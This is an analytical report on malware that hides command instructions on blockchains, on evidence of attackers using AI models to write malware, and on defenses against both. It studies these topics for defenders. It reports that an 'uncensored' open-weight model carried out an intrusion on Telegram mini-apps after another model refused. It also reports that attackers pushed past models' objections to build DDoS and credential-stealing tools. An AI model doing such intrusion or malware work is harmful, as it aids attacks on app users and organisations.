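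In May 2025, shortly before Chainalysis's dividing line, Microsoft and law enforcement agencies seized or blocked about 2,300 domains behind Lumma, one of the infostealers that ClearFake had distributed. The takedown gave criminals a good reason to look for more durable infrastructure. Its timing fits the rise about as well as that of the AI releases, but it doesn't explain why North Korean or Iranian groups would have become more active.

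Uneven enforcement could have encouraged all of these groups. Kojusner and colleagues contacted the companies whose services UNC5342's malware used to read the blockchains. Some acted quickly, but several did not respond, and the researchers warned that this made the technique more likely to spread. If they were right, attackers should increasingly favor services that ignore complaints. That shift would be visible in malware and network records but not on the blockchain, because reading a blockchain leaves no entry in the ledger.

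Unlike the other explanations, better detection would mean that the rise is partly an illusion. If Chainalysis missed much of the activity before July 2025, its average for that period should go up as it finds more accounts, and the percentage increase should shrink. If most of the newly discovered accounts started after that date, the rise is more likely to be real.

Several of these causes could have worked together. An attacker who lost a server in a takedown might have read Google's report, decided to copy the method and asked an open-weight model to write the contract. The model would have saved some time, but the attacker would already have had a reason to switch and a design to follow. Without the model, the same malicious writes might have appeared a few days later.

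## What do other studies show about attackers' use of AI to write malware?

Attackers use AI models to write malware, and several companies published evidence of this in 2026. Very little of it concerns blockchains, but it helps show how much a model changes an attacker's work and whether attackers need an open-weight model.

### Twelve files out of 405

For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42 gathered 405 files with some connection to AI and searched for them in records from customers of its parent company, Palo Alto Networks. Only 12 of the files, or 3%, had appeared on customers' computers.

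Most of the others were never part of a real attack. Researchers wrote many of them to demonstrate a technique, and companies uploaded some to test their own defenses. Others were ordinary malware that used the name of a popular AI product as bait.

Unit 42 deliberately used broad criteria, so neither 405 nor 12 is a count of AI-written malware. It included one of the 12 files only because attackers had distributed it alongside AI-themed lures. The clearest case of AI-written code among the 12 is FunkSec, a ransomware program that several research teams believe was written partly with AI. FunkSec accounts for seven of the 12 files in the study's text but eight in its list.

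The number of files is also a poor guide to the number of victims. One of the 12, a backdoor disguised as a recipe app, turned up at more than 50 organizations, though Palo Alto Networks says its products blocked it there.

The dates limit the study further. The records from customers' computers run from December 2024 to June 2025, and the network records from June 2024 to June 2025, dates that Kovacs leaves out of his summary. The records therefore end just before the period in which Chainalysis found more malicious writes, and they can't show what attackers did with the models released in July 2025. Unit 42 doesn't say when the 405 files first appeared. Any file created after June 2025 could not have been in the records, so it would have counted among the 97% no matter how many people it infected.

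Unit 42 also searched by hash, a fingerprint that identifies exact copies of a file. Changing a single character in the file changes its hash, so if an attacker used AI to make a new version for every victim, the search would miss every version that was not among the 405.

The study does not support the claim about success rates in Kovacs's headline. Unit 42 did not run the same search on malware written without AI, so there is no ordinary success rate to compare with its 3%. Its evidence that AI speeds up development is also weak. FunkSec's developer compiled seven versions in six days in January 2025, which Unit 42 takes as a sign of AI assistance, but a programmer making small changes can compile several versions in a day.

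### 22,331 files with signs of AI

The security company Arctic Wolf found far more files by looking for signs that a model had written the code. Between February 2025 and February 2026, 22,331 files in several malware collections matched its detection rules. The rule with the most matches, 30% of the total, flagged emoji in scripts, mainly Windows batch files. Other rules flagged unusually long comments, or programs that contact an AI service while they run.

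Programmers rarely type emoji into code, so it is sensible to look for emoji when trying to detect AI-written malware. But a rule that searches for them can also match a harmless script, or one in which a person typed the emoji.

When Arctic Wolf collected the files, signature-based antivirus programs, which look for known malware, detected nothing in 39% of them. Arctic Wolf takes this as a sign that much of the malware has a new structure, but some of the files may have gone undetected because they are harmless or broken. The researchers found scripts that tried to load Mimikatz, a Windows program for stealing passwords, as if it were a Python library, and so crashed before doing anything malicious.

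Arctic Wolf linked only 1.4% of the files, or about 310, to known targeted attacks or known groups. It says the overwhelming majority came from "unknown or lower-skill actors", but an unknown attacker may be highly skilled. Skilled attackers are also more likely to remove the comments and emoji, and files without them might not match the rules.

The study's monthly figures cover the months before and after mid-2025, when Chainalysis's earlier period ends. Arctic Wolf counted an average of about 1,690 files a month from March to June 2025 and about 1,950 a month from July 2025 to January 2026, a rise of 16%. These averages leave out February 2025 and February 2026, for which the data may be incomplete. Malicious blockchain writes rose by 440% between Chainalysis's two periods, which divide at roughly the same point.

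If the July models had caused a huge increase in AI-written malware, these figures should probably show a larger increase. They could miss some of it if newer models leave fewer signs of AI use in their code, and Arctic Wolf warns that its monthly counts are incomplete.

The big jump came earlier, from 155 files in February 2025 to 1,441 in March. Arctic Wolf links it to the release of DeepSeek R1 in January, but the figures start after that release, so they include no earlier months for comparison.

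### "deepseek_" in a file name

Arctic Wolf's case that attackers favored DeepSeek rests partly on file names. It reports that more than half of the files in a subset it reviewed by hand had names beginning with "deepseek_". The company describes examining 92 scripts by hand, out of more than 22,000 files. It chose them partly because they had distinctive clues to their origin. A model's name in the file name is such a clue, so the share in the whole collection could be much lower.

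A file name is weak evidence that an AI model wrote the code, because anyone can change the name. An attacker may name a file after DeepSeek because the model wrote the code, to make victims think they are opening a DeepSeek product, or to mislead investigators. Anyone who later uploads the file to a malware collection can also rename it.

Citation markers inside the code are better evidence. DeepSeek inserts them when it uses web search to answer a question, and a programmer would have no reason to type them. Arctic Wolf found these markers in comments and in the code itself, which suggests that attackers pasted in DeepSeek's answers without reading them closely.

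The markers also suggest that these attackers used DeepSeek's own online service, which includes web search, though someone running the model privately could connect it to a search tool. If they did use the online service, DeepSeek could have seen and blocked their requests, so they would have lacked the privacy that is supposed to attract criminals to open-weight models such as DeepSeek's.

### What attackers typed

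Cisco Talos examined logs from attackers' AI coding assistants rather than guessing from finished malware. Assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor log the user's requests on the user's machine, and some attackers had accidentally exposed these logs online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported the findings on 4 August and said the attackers mostly used closed models.

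One attacker apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs and wanted software to flood websites with traffic. The attacker seemed to know little about programming, but an AI model produced the basic tools. For each fix, the attacker then had to get past the model's objections, which increased as the purpose became clear.

Another operator had AI build and run a system for sending bulk email. The system could send messages, but Talos says the model spent a substantial share of the sessions fixing problems its earlier changes had caused.

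A French-speaking attacker got further, using AI to turn public research on React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, into an automated system for stealing passwords and source code. File names suggest that the system collected data from 54 of the 9,180 machines on its target list, or about 0.6%. Talos rates the attacker as a novice-to-intermediate programmer who was better at running break-ins than at writing the tools for them.

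Talos concludes that attackers' existing skill largely determines what they achieve with AI. The case studies support this, but Talos doesn't say how many attackers it studied, so it's hard to tell how typical they are. Attackers who leave their logs exposed on the internet are also likely to be more careless than most.

### Accounts that Anthropic banned

Anthropic, which makes the closed model Claude, can see requests from attackers who never expose their logs. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) had used AI to prepare for attacks by developing malware, while only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside a victim's network.

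The researchers chose these accounts because there was enough detail about what each one did. Someone who spends a week building malware leaves more detail than someone who asks two suspicious questions, so the 67% may overstate the share of malware developers among attackers in general.

Activity in the category that includes malware development fell by 12% between the first and second halves of the year, while requests for help finding user accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9%. The second half began around September 2025, when malicious blockchain writes should already have been increasing, but there was no matching surge in malware writing among these accounts. Guru and colleagues also saw more specialized attackers building C2 infrastructure in those months, which could include blockchain dead drops.

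The researchers also gave each account a risk score, and the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Anthropic designed the score, and the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of Anthropic's score (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match). The score covers the attacker's intent, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential damage, while Talos looked at how well attackers' projects turned out. The two findings can both be true, although they seem to conflict, because a beginner can ask for something very dangerous and end up with a version that barely works.

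### Did attackers need an open-weight model?

The Talos logs and the Anthropic accounts show that attackers could get substantial help with malware from closed models. The 560 accounts come from a single provider. If closed models were already helping hundreds of people develop malware, attackers did not need the open-weight releases of July 2025 to get that help.

Closing an account may not stop an attacker for long, either. According to Axios, some attackers in the Talos study appeared to be using compromised corporate AI accounts, so they could presumably move to another stolen account when they lost one.

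But neither study can show that closed models matter more than open-weight ones. Anthropic sees only its own customers, and Talos relied largely on logs that people leave behind when they use online AI services. An attacker who ran a model privately and kept the machine secure would not appear in either study.

One of the Talos cases gives some support to Chainalysis's emphasis on models without restrictions. A Spanish-speaking attacker was looking for weaknesses in small apps that run inside Telegram and handle cryptocurrency. When an AI model refused to help, the attacker switched to an "uncensored" one, which did the work quickly. Such models are usually open-weight models modified to stop them refusing. The attacker's AI agent copied a database from at least one app, containing more than 1,300 users and several hundred wallet records.

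The lack of safeguards clearly helped this attacker. But developers of closed models have good reason to block requests for help breaking into other people's apps, unlike requests for a simple smart contract.

### Traces of AI in blockchain malware

No public report from 2026 appears to contain direct evidence, such as recovered prompts or telltale code comments, that AI wrote the part of any malware that reads from or writes to a blockchain. The closest case is CanisterWorm, which spread through the npm code registry in March 2026.

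Eriksen (2026), in *TeamPCP deploys CanisterWorm on NPM following Trivy compromise*, reports that packages infected with CanisterWorm installed a backdoor. About every 50 minutes, the backdoor checked a "canister" (a smart contract on the Internet Computer blockchain) for the web address of a program to download and run. If the address led to YouTube, the backdoor did nothing, so the attackers could switch their malware on and off by changing the address. The security company Socket later counted 141 malicious package files across more than 66 packages, according to The Hacker News (2026).

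Eriksen writes that the script the attackers used to spread the malware "appears to be entirely vibecoded". Vibe coding means telling an AI model what a program should do and using the code it writes with little or no checking. The script has neat explanatory comments and emoji in its status messages, and the attackers did not try to hide its purpose.

His judgement covers the spreading script, not the backdoor that reads the canister. The Hacker News applied it to "the worm", which readers could take to mean all of the malware. The function that reads the canister is less than ten lines long because the canister answers an ordinary web request, so a model would have saved a competent programmer very little time writing it.

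The spreading script was more useful to the attackers because it could put their malware into 28 packages in under a minute. AI may therefore have helped malware that used a blockchain dead drop reach more machines, without contributing to the dead drop itself. Chainalysis may not have counted this campaign, since Wikitree's summary of its findings gives no example from the Internet Computer.

GlassWorm, the malware that reads web addresses from Solana memos, provides weaker evidence of AI use. *Glassworm Is Back* (Makari, 2026) reports that a search found at least 151 affected GitHub repositories in March. The attackers had hidden malicious code among realistic minor edits. Makari says they may have used AI to write the edits or adapted earlier ones. The subheading of Tom's Hardware's *Invisible malicious code attacks 151 GitHub repos and VS Code* mentions only AI.

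Another article from The Hacker News (2026) describes an offshoot of the campaign in which the attackers added their code to developers' genuine edits and kept the original messages, authors and dates. Doing this doesn't require AI. Even if AI wrote the edits in the other repositories, it was used to disguise the malware, not to connect it to Solana.

The best evidence about a state-backed group comes from *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026), a study for the security company Expel. It describes a North Korean group that sends developers coding tests containing malware. The group's programs include INVISIBLEFERRET, the backdoor that UNC5342 stored on Ethereum. Expel found that the group used ChatGPT and the coding assistant Cursor. The attackers accidentally leaked some of their prompts, which confirmed that AI had written two new tools, including a web page for monitoring victims' keystrokes.

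OpenAI told Expel that a small number of accounts had made limited use of ChatGPT, not "sustained or broad malware development". Several North Korean groups share the INVISIBLEFERRET malware, so these attackers may not be the ones who put it on Ethereum. The leaked prompts show that North Korean operators write some of their tools with AI, but not that they used AI for blockchain code.

The lack of direct traces is only weak evidence that AI was not involved. Interviewed in *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026), Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security lists tidy comments, similarly worded log messages and emoji as common signs of AI-written scripts. She adds that code with these features does not always come from a model, and that compiling code removes its comments. Developers compile smart contracts before putting them on a blockchain, and UNC5342 also scrambles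 its programs, so few of these signs would survive in either.

### Speed, volume and success

Arctic Wolf calls AI-assisted malware a routine part of attackers' work, while Unit 42 says that most of it is experiments and tests. Both could be right, because each company saw a different stage of the process.

| Study | What the researchers examined | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Guru and colleagues | Requests from banned Claude accounts | Users of other models, and accounts Anthropic did not catch |
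| Cisco Talos | Logs that attackers accidentally exposed | Careful attackers and many private models |
| Arctic Wolf | Files with signs of AI-written code | AI-written code without those signs |
| Unit 42 | Exact copies of known files on customers' systems | Altered copies, other companies' customers and anything after June 2025 |

Suppose someone uses Claude to write 20 versions of a password stealer but never infects anyone. Anthropic might count one account and Arctic Wolf might count 20 files, while Unit 42 would find none of them on its customers' machines.

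The companies also have products to promote. Unit 42 and Arctic Wolf both emphasize that their software detects AI-written malware, and neither has much reason to look for cases where it failed.

AI very probably makes attackers faster at writing tools. In the Talos logs, people with limited programming skills got usable software out of a model, and North Korean operators would have little reason to keep using models that slowed them down. It is unclear how much faster AI makes them, because none of these studies compared similar attackers with and without it. In a September report on its own cases, Anthropic (2026) tries to estimate how much more harm attackers caused with AI than they would have without it. Such estimates always involve some guesswork, since nobody can observe the attack that would have happened otherwise.

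AI has probably increased the volume of malware too, though Arctic Wolf's monthly counts suggest that much of the increase came before July 2025. That timing fits poorly with the idea that the July models caused any sudden fivefold rise. A skilled team could still have used AI to produce new payloads more often without leaving the signs Arctic Wolf looks for.

There is much less evidence that AI makes an individual attack more likely to succeed. Talos describes a Portuguese-speaking operator whose AI-written tool tried about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. But attackers can do more damage without a better success rate by making more attempts. Someone who makes ten times as many attempts and succeeds half as often still has five times as many victims.

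## Can blockchain dead drops be detected or disrupted?

Chainalysis says that hiding malware instructions on a blockchain makes them "nearly impossible to seize or take down". Kojusner and colleagues at Google write that operations using this technique are "not unstoppable". Both can be right because no one can delete the instructions from the ledger, but defenders can interfere when infected machines try to retrieve them.

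Google argues that neither UNC5142 nor UNC5342 connected to a blockchain directly. UNC5142's malware sent its read-only queries to an RPC provider. UNC5342's malware used API services, such as websites for searching the ledger, which put another layer of software between the user and the blockchain. Ordinary companies run both types of service and can refuse a request or suspend a customer, much as a web hosting company can.

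Defenders can also act before the malware makes that request, or after it gets an answer.

### Preventing the infection

Measures that stop an infection work whether or not the attackers use a blockchain. Kojusner and colleagues recommend countering fake update notices like ClearFake's with policies that an employer can apply to every copy of Chrome it manages. One blocks downloads of program files such as .exe and .msi, so an employee who believes the notice still can't save the malware. Another installs browser updates automatically, so the company can tell its staff, "You will never be asked to manually update Chrome."

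These policies cost little, but IT staff have to download programs for employees. The policies are less useful against ClickFix, because the malware arrives without a browser download. Employees would need a separate warning about ClickFix.

The policies do even less against fake job interviews, because they don't block source code. Running a coding test on an isolated machine with no passwords or cryptocurrency wallets would be safer, but that takes extra time, and a candidate trying to impress an employer may not bother.

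### Asking providers to refuse requests

An RPC or API provider can see which contract or account a request concerns, so it can refuse requests for a malicious contract while still serving all others. When Google's analysts contacted the API companies that UNC5342 relied on, some acted quickly, but several never responded.

The provider's address is a weak point because it is usually fixed in the malware, as the C2 server's address used to be. Attackers can update a contract in minutes, but an infected machine can't read the update if every provider listed in the malware blocks its requests. If their provider had blocked them, ClearFake's operators would have had to return to the websites they had hacked and insert a new provider's address.

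Attackers reduce this risk by listing several providers. JADESNOW queried at least three ledger-search services at once, and Netskope found three RPC providers in the ChainDrop malware. If four out of five providers would act on a complaint, there would be only about an even chance that three chosen at random would all act. An attacker who knew which companies ignored complaints could do much better.

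Netskope is pessimistic about disruption. It argues that no one can force a public blockchain to censor reads, and that attackers can easily switch providers. Switching is easy for an attacker preparing a new campaign, but less easy on infected machines that already carry a fixed list of providers.

Refusing requests also creates work for the provider's staff, who have to check each complaint because a mistaken block could break a legitimate program. Suspending an account isn't always practical either. UNC5342's malware could use a free key that one service offers to all developers, so disabling it would affect every developer who uses it.

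Researchers can also have a warning added to a contract's page on BscScan, a website for looking up records on the BNB Smart Chain. The warning may alert people who visit the page, but it doesn't stop malware from reading the contract.

An attacker could avoid these companies by running a full node. Kojusner and colleagues did not see either group do so, and they consider it cumbersome and risky. A node needs a lot of computing resources, takes a long time to synchronize with the network and leaves traces that investigators can follow. If infected machines all connected to the attacker's node, someone could also take that server down.

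### Watching traffic that leaves the network

A company that can't influence the providers can still look for requests to them on its own network. In his November 2026 article for Cisco Talos, Raghuprasad advises security teams to rely less on fixed lists of bad domains and to monitor for unusual outgoing traffic in JSON-RPC, the standard format for requests to a blockchain node.

Lists of bad domains don't help much because malware and legitimate software contact the same providers. For its newsletter *Reputation Radar #21* (2026), the security company Reput.io looked up several widely used RPC services in its own database of website reputations. All were listed as popular and legitimate.

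Knowing which machine made the request is more useful. A laptop in the finance department has little reason to query the BNB Smart Chain. According to the newsletter, Talos suggests recording how a company's developers normally use blockchains, then flagging requests that are automated and unusually frequent.

Some malware makes too few requests to stand out this way. CanisterWorm's backdoor checked its contract only about once every 50 minutes, and ClearFake's loader ran only when someone opened a hacked page.

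Netskope recommends checking which program made the request. It says that a request from a browser or wallet is benign, while one from another program, such as Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside the browser), confirms malware. Neither rule is reliable, because ClearFake's loader ran inside the visitor's browser and blockchain developers routinely use Node.js for legitimate work.

The security company Elastic takes a more cautious approach in a detection rule in detection.fyi's *Potential Etherhiding C2 via Blockchain Connection*. The rule flags programs that run scripts and contact blockchain services. Elastic then advises the analyst to check whether cryptocurrency software is expected on that machine.

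Blockchain dead drops are hardest to detect among UNC5342's targets, because many of them are cryptocurrency developers whose computers may query blockchains all day for legitimate reasons.

The newsletter reports that Talos also recommends inspecting the contents of RPC traffic for oddly encoded data. This could catch a malicious program on its way to a developer's computer. But most of the traffic is encrypted, so the company would first have to decrypt its employees' connections, which takes extra equipment and can expose private information to the security team.

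Attackers can also avoid a detection rule by changing small details. VMRay's *Threat intelligence insights pivoting off the blockchain* describes how the company's existing rules missed a new version of ZigCryptoStealer, a program that steals cryptocurrency. The attackers had switched from the BNB test network to the main one, so the malware contacted a different address but otherwise used the same technique.

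### Blocking all blockchain traffic

A company could avoid much of this analysis by blocking every request to a blockchain. According to 채, Chainalysis considers this unrealistic because it would also disrupt wallets, exchanges and decentralized finance (financial services that run on smart contracts). Attackers could also move to a blockchain that defenders had not blocked.

This is a strong objection to blocking blockchains across a whole country or at a cryptocurrency exchange, but a much weaker one to an accounting firm blocking them on its own computers. The firm might inconvenience a few employees who trade cryptocurrency at work, but its business would continue as usual. Elastic recommends blocking blockchain services that a business doesn't need.

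Someone still has to maintain the list of blocked services, because the malware needs only one that is missing from it. The company also has to decide where to apply the block. Chrome's blocklist, which Kojusner and colleagues recommend, can include the addresses of blockchain nodes and still works when an employee takes a laptop home. It could stop ClearFake's loader, which runs in the browser, but not JADESNOW, which runs outside it. An office firewall covers every program but may not protect the laptop at home.

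A cryptocurrency company can allow blockchain requests only from the machines that need them. This would protect its finance and personnel departments, but it would leave its developers exposed.

### Looking in the machine's memory

Malware has to decrypt an encrypted payload on the victim's machine before using it, so Raghuprasad also recommends analysing the memory of employees' computers. According to *Reputation Radar #21*, Talos advises watching for the small decryption step that comes just before the malware first contacts its C2 server.

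This method can catch programs that a disk search would miss, such as the backdoor that JADESNOW runs in memory. It also doesn't depend on which blockchain or provider the attackers chose.

But the company needs suitable security software on every machine, and analysts to deal with false alarms from browsers and the many other ordinary programs that constantly decrypt data. The malware is already running by this stage, so if the software only raises an alarm, a password stealer may steal passwords before anyone responds.

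### Blocking the final server

In most of these attacks, the data on the blockchain eventually leads to an ordinary server. An analyst who has the malware can repeat its query, decode the server's address and block it. The hosting company can also shut the server down.

Encrypting the messages often gives attackers little protection, because the malware needs the key to read them. Google found the keys to Glupteba's Bitcoin messages in samples of the malware and published them.

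Endor Labs' *The unkillable C2* points out that attackers can respond by updating the contract. However, defenders can read the update as easily as infected machines can. A program that checked the contract every minute could add each new server to a blocklist soon after the attackers posted it. The attackers would not see these checks on the ledger.

This would force the attackers to replace servers much more often, and servers cost far more than blockchain updates. But it works only for contracts researchers have already found, and it protects only networks that use the blocklist. It also doesn't stop commands that operators write directly into a contract, as Aeternum's operators do.

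INVISIBLEFERRET can be easier to block. The version that Kojusner and colleagues analysed connects to its server through port 3306, normally used for databases. Few office laptops need to reach an unfamiliar database on the internet, so a company could block those connections without affecting its blockchain traffic. The attackers could choose another port in the next version.

### Tracing attackers through the ledger

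Because the ledger keeps every update, investigators can link wallets, contracts and campaigns long after the servers have gone.

Researchers used this approach before EtherHiding was named. *Beating the Blockchain*, a 2018 paper for the Black Hat security conference, describes how addresses and wallets can help link malicious domains on Namecoin and Emercoin, a cryptocurrency with a similar naming system.

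SecurityWeek's *Glupteba Botnet Still Active Despite Google’s Disruption Efforts* reports that Nozomi later used the method on a larger scale, analysing more than 1,500 Glupteba samples and scanning the entire Bitcoin blockchain. Nozomi identified four campaigns, beginning in June 2019, April 2020, November 2021 and June 2022. The first used one Bitcoin address to distribute C2 domains, while the fourth used more than a dozen, probably to make defenders' work harder.

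Careful attackers can leave fewer links by using a new wallet for each campaign and funding it through a service that handles many people's money. UNC5142 lacked the discipline to do this and reused an intermediary wallet.

Outsiders can rarely check whether an investigator has linked the right wallets. *Ghost Clusters*, by Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, could test Chainalysis's attributions because it had data from three criminal services that authorities had seized. Investigators are unlikely to get similar records from hackers in North Korea or Iran.

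Tracing blockchain transactions may help police identify a suspect or help an exchange freeze stolen money, but it doesn't disconnect an infected machine. Someone still has to block the contract or the server.

### The Glupteba takedown

Google's action against Glupteba in December 2021 gives some idea of how much a takedown can achieve. Machines infected with Glupteba normally received commands from ordinary servers. If those servers failed, the machines checked the latest transaction from one of three Bitcoin addresses for a new domain.

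Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* says the company worked with Cloudflare and other firms to take down servers and put warning pages in front of malicious domains. Over the previous year, Google had removed about 63 million Google Docs files used to distribute the malware. It also sued two people it believed were operating the botnet from Russia.

Google warned that the operators would probably try to regain control through Bitcoin. They could still use it to send infected machines new directions, but they also needed a working server, and Google had published everything defenders needed to find the server's domain. The Record's *Google disrupts Glupteba botnet, files lawsuit against two Russians* overstated the backup's power by reporting that it still let the operators control every infected machine.

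The backup does not seem to have kept the campaign going for long. SecurityWeek reported that the campaign that began in November 2021 stopped after about two months, probably because of Google's action. Nozomi found that the operators took six months to build the next one. It made more use of Tor, a network that hides a server's location.

In November 2022, Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* reported 78% fewer infected machines than a year earlier. The figure is Google's own, and it reflects closed accounts, lost servers and any machines that victims had cleaned or thrown away, so it can't show how many machines reconnected through Bitcoin.

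The figure also came just before Glupteba recovered again. Unit 42 found it infecting devices worldwide from December 2022 into 2023.

Glupteba's operators could rebuild partly because they bought infections from other criminals. Unit 42 found one seller asking $1,200 for 1,000 installations in the United States, $500 in Europe and $70 elsewhere. At those prices, a botnet can recover from a takedown without reconnecting to its old machines. A blockchain backup is probably more useful to UNC5342, which may spend weeks persuading a single developer to run its malware.

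Google also won its lawsuit, and the court ordered the defendants and their US lawyer to pay Google's legal fees. SecurityWeek reports that the two defendants had offered Google information about the botnet's Bitcoin addresses in exchange for $1 million each and a promise not to report them to law enforcement. Google considered the offer extortion and notified law enforcement.

Defenders would most want the private key to those addresses. Police who obtained it in an arrest could effectively seize the dead drop by posting a new transaction that directs infected machines to their own server.

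### GlassWorm in 2026

On 26 May 2026, the security company CrowdStrike, Google and the security non-profit Shadowserver Foundation attacked every channel of the GlassWorm botnet at once, according to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm*. iTnews' *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs* notes that earlier reports had suggested no one could shut the botnet down because it used Solana.

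SecurityWeek's *GlassWorm Botnet Disrupted* lists three other C2 channels that GlassWorm had: Google Calendar, the BitTorrent file-sharing network and ordinary rented servers. Defenders had good reason to act against all four at once, because the operators could have used any remaining channel to send infected machines new instructions.

CrowdStrike says the action cut the operators off from their infected machines. It can't have erased the Solana memos, so the partners presumably blocked access to them or disabled the servers the memos pointed to. In September, Netskope published instructions for reading a GlassWorm server address from one of those memos.

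The operators can still post new memos if they have the key to their Solana account. CrowdStrike's announcement describes only the immediate result, and Glupteba's next campaign appeared six months after Google's takedown.
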